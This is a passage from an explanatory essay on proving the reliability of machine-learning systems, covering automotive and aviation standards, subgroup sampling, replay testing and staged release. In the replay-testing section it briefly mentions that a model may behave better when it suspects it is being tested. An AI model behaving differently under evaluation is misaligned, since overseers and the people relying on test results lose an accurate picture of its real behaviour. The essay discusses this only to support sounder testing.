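This helps with sparse regions, because developers must decide which rare conditions matter before they collect the data. It would not have fixed the small transformer that failed at long carries, because that model already had extra examples and needed another layer.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that somebody has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole car into an error rate for the AI component. Suppose the limit is one death per 100 million hours, a pedestrian steps in front of the car once every 1,000 hours, and one in ten missed pedestrians dies. The detector may then miss at most

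(1/100,000,000) / (1/1,000 × 1/10) = 1 in 10,000

of these pedestrians. If pedestrians step out ten times as often in some cities, the permitted rate there is one in 100,000. Developers rarely know such figures well, and according to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, the conversion is not available for cars that drive themselves but can ask a human to take over.

### European aviation guidance

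The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still turning its advice on machine learning into formal rules. Its main document is a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, on systems that assist people or work with them as a team. In November 2025, EASA published proposed specifications, with three months for public comment according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and EASA intends to add generative AI later. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, which would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

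In a 2026 paper for aviation authorities, EASA asks for evidence that a system works safely and reliably throughout its declared operational domain. It also expects developers to control how they collect and label data and how representative the data are.

A data set can be "representative" because it matches the proportions of real use or because it has enough examples of every condition, however rare. Testers need the first kind to estimate how well a model generalises on average, and the second to cover the domain. If one landing in 10,000 takes place in heavy snow, a data set of 50,000 landings that mirrors real use would contain only about five in heavy snow. Developers could add 5,000 snowy landings to cover that condition, but snow would then have far too much influence on an unweighted average. Hodge and colleagues list both completeness and balance among the qualities that a data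 set needs.

Testers can have both if they measure each condition separately and combine the results:

overall failure rate = sum of (share of real use × failure rate) over all conditions.

This requires a reasonable estimate of each condition's share.

### Why ordinary machine-learning practice falls short

The National Academies committee found that current machine-learning components do not meet safety-critical standards. It compared an image classifier that was right 97% of the time with a common requirement that a system fail at most once in a billion. The comparison is loose, because misclassifying one photograph is not the same as causing an accident, and a car captures each obstacle in many video frames. More usefully, the committee explained that training minimises the average error, so a model may do worse on rare cases if that improves its results on common ones.

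Dietterich, who served on the committee, also criticises how developers collect data. He says they usually gather as much as they can from any available source, much of it collected for other purposes, so nobody knows whether it covers the operational domain. In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, Frueh (2025) reports the view of the committee's chair, George Pappas, that safety engineers restrict a system's domain until they can make it safe enough, whereas machine-learning researchers try to build models that work everywhere.

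The committee recommends that developers first catalogue scenarios, then set an accuracy target for each one, stricter where errors would do more harm, and collect data until the model meets it. A separate team writes its own data requirements and collects its own test data. If several teams independently arrive at similar requirements, that is some evidence that they are sound.

Separate targets also protect against changes in how common each scenario is. If a model fails on at most 1% of inputs in every scenario, it fails on at most 1% in any mixture of them. The cancer detector that missed one in three subsolid tumours would not have met such a target, despite its overall detection rate of 95%.

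But a catalogue can become very large. Ten factors, such as weather, lighting and traffic, with three levels each produce 59,049 combinations, and testing each one 300 times would take almost 18 million tests. Developers therefore have to merge combinations, and the average for a merged group can again hide a failure. The committee adds that some assumptions, such as whether the data vary in all the ways that matter, are impossible to check before deployment.

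### Arguments for releasing a general-purpose model

The committee described the state of knowledge at the end of 2024 and did not focus on software such as chatbots. But it noted that developers define the scope of large general-purpose models only implicitly, through their training data, and that nobody can scale existing verification methods to give meaningful guarantees for these models. A chatbot accepts any text, so it has no defined operating conditions like "freeways in daylight". Its developers have to base their case for its safety on tests, safeguards and monitoring.

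The debate-based safety case that Buhl and colleagues propose for a future AI agent avoids part of this problem by restricting the agent to research tasks inside a company, where a few errors should do little harm. OpenAI's October 2025 report on mental-health conversations covers a product already in use. It combines a test on deliberately hard conversations with an estimate from real traffic, but the estimate gives only a relative improvement, so it doesn't show how many people still receive a bad reply.

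Developers can also test a model on real traffic before release by replaying old conversations. They remove personal details, give the new model a conversation up to the user's last message, and judge its answer. The questions then appear in the same proportions as in real use, with the typing errors and missing context that test writers tend to leave out. Replayed conversations may also be harder to recognise as tests, which helps when a model behaves better if it suspects it is being tested.

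Replay is less useful for long conversations, because each user message after the first responded to the old model. If the new model would have given different advice at the start, the rest of the conversation would have gone differently. An agent's actions are even harder to replay, since testers can't let it send the same emails or delete the same files again. Old traffic also contains no examples of uses that begin after release.

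Rare groups also remain a problem. Replaying more conversations helps, but a group that makes up 0.1% of use will contribute only about 100 of every 100,000 conversations replayed.

### Sampling by subgroup

Suppose a medical chatbot gives harmful advice in half of its conversations about children's doses, and conversations on that topic make up 0.1% of its use. It will give this harmful advice in about 500 of every million conversations. A random test of 1,000 conversations has a 37% chance of including none about children's doses and a 61% chance of including none with the harmful advice.

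If testers instead draw 300 conversations from this subgroup, they will find about 150 failures. The margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 300) ≈ 0.057,

so they can estimate the failure rate to within about six percentage points. A random sample would need about 300,000 conversations to include 300 from the subgroup.

Reserving 300 of 1,000 test conversations for the subgroup leaves 700 for everything else. If the model passed all 700, the upper limit on its failure rate outside the subgroup would be 0.43%, compared with 0.3% if it passed 1,000.

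The testers also have to find the 300 conversations. If they search 300,000 old conversations with software that wrongly flags 1% of the irrelevant ones, people will have to read about 3,300 conversations, of which about 3,000 will be false alarms. The software may also miss parents who describe the problem in unusual words, and the model may do worst on those conversations.

### The costs of other tests

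Repeating prompts leaves fewer runs for testing new ones. With 10,000 runs, testers can try 10,000 prompts once or 100 prompts 100 times each. Running a prompt 100 times gives them a 95% chance of catching a failure that happens 3% of the time. But a random set of 100 prompts has a 90% chance of containing nothing about children's doses. Testers could test broadly first, then repeat the prompts where a failure would do the most harm.

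Searching for failures requires a realistic simulator or another way to generate valid inputs. Dietterich describes AdvSim, a program that changes how nearby vehicles move to make a simulated self-driving car crash. These changes increased collisions by 376%. After being retrained on these cases, the driving system still crashed in 17.7% of the altered scenarios. Neither figure is an estimate of how often the car would crash in normal traffic.

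Importance sampling can provide such an estimate by sampling likely failures more often and then correcting for the oversampling. In another of Dietterich's examples, software had to detect runways. A guided method put 57.2% of its samples in regions where the software failed, compared with 0.6% for random sampling, and estimated the failure probability at 0.58%. This estimate requires a model of how often each situation occurs, and an error in that model carries over into the estimate.

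Developers also need new tests after they fix a problem. If they train the chatbot on the 300 conversations about children's doses, it may learn those answers without improving on other questions about children's doses. To find out, they need 300 new conversations, which may take months to collect for a rare subgroup. Pan and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts whenever the prompt, the model or its tools change, because the old evidence may no longer apply. A company that updates its model every week would find it hard to repeat every expensive test.

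Safeguards can limit the harm from errors that testing misses. For example, ordinary software could block any answer that recommends more than the maximum adult dose. This would block many fatal errors but also some correct answers, since doctors occasionally prescribe more than the usual maximum. It would also let through every dose that is safe for adults but fatal for a small child. Even if the safeguard blocked 99% of dangerous doses overall, it could miss all of those recommended for children.

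### Subgroups nobody has thought of

Testers can't sample a subgroup that they don't know exists, and scenario catalogues have the same limitation. Developers can respond with monitoring, staged release and redundancy, which work without a list of subgroups.

Monitoring often looks for unfamiliar inputs, which the National Academies committee wants developers to detect, collect and use for retraining. A failure on a familiar input may not trigger this kind of monitoring, so Dietterich suggests counting near misses as well. These can be hard to recognise. If a pedestrian jumps out of the way of a car that would have hit them, the car may still record that it kept the required distance of two metres. To detect the near miss, it would have to work out what would have happened if the pedestrian had not moved.

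In a staged release, developers give the system to a small share of users first. Suppose a full release would bring ten million uses a day, and one use in a million belongs to an unknown subgroup on which the system always fails. If developers start with 1% of that traffic for 30 days, they can expect three failures instead of 300. The chance of detecting the problem in that time is 95% if monitoring catches every failure, but only 26% if it catches one in ten. Early users may also differ from later ones, and a staged release doesn't help if even one failure would be unacceptable.

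Redundancy means adding components that can compensate for one another's errors, such as a radar alongside a camera. If six detectors each missed 3% of obstacles independently, all six would miss the same obstacle less than once in a billion times. But if all six fail together in one situation in a million, the combined failure rate is at least a thousand times the target of one in a billion. Detectors trained on the same data are especially likely to share such a weakness.

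### How to word a claim

Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence for the exact version in use. A claim that a chatbot is "99.9% safe on in-distribution medical questions" has none of these. A better claim for the medical chatbot, after its developers have fixed the problem with children's doses, might be:

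> In a random sample of 30,000 English-language requests that users sent in October, version 4.2 never recommended a dose above the published maximum for the patient's age, so we can say with 95% confidence that the error rate for such requests is below 1 in 10,000. It also made no such error in a separate random sample of 300 requests about children's doses, none of which the developers had used in training, so we can say with 95% confidence that the rate for these requests is below 1%. These limits assume that the pharmacists who checked the answers made no mistakes and that future users will ask similar questions in similar proportions. The developers did not test other languages, conversations of more than ten messages, or users who try to defeat the safeguards.

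The claim clearly covers only excessive doses, not doses that are too low or dangerous combinations of medicines. A hospital can also use it to calculate how many excessive doses could still occur. If the chatbot handles ten million such requests a month and 0.1% of them are about children's doses, the 1% limit permits up to 100 excessive doses a month for children. The hospital may decide that this is too many and ask for a larger test on children's doses. To bring the limit down to one a month, the developers would need to test the chatbot on 30,000 requests about children's doses without an error.
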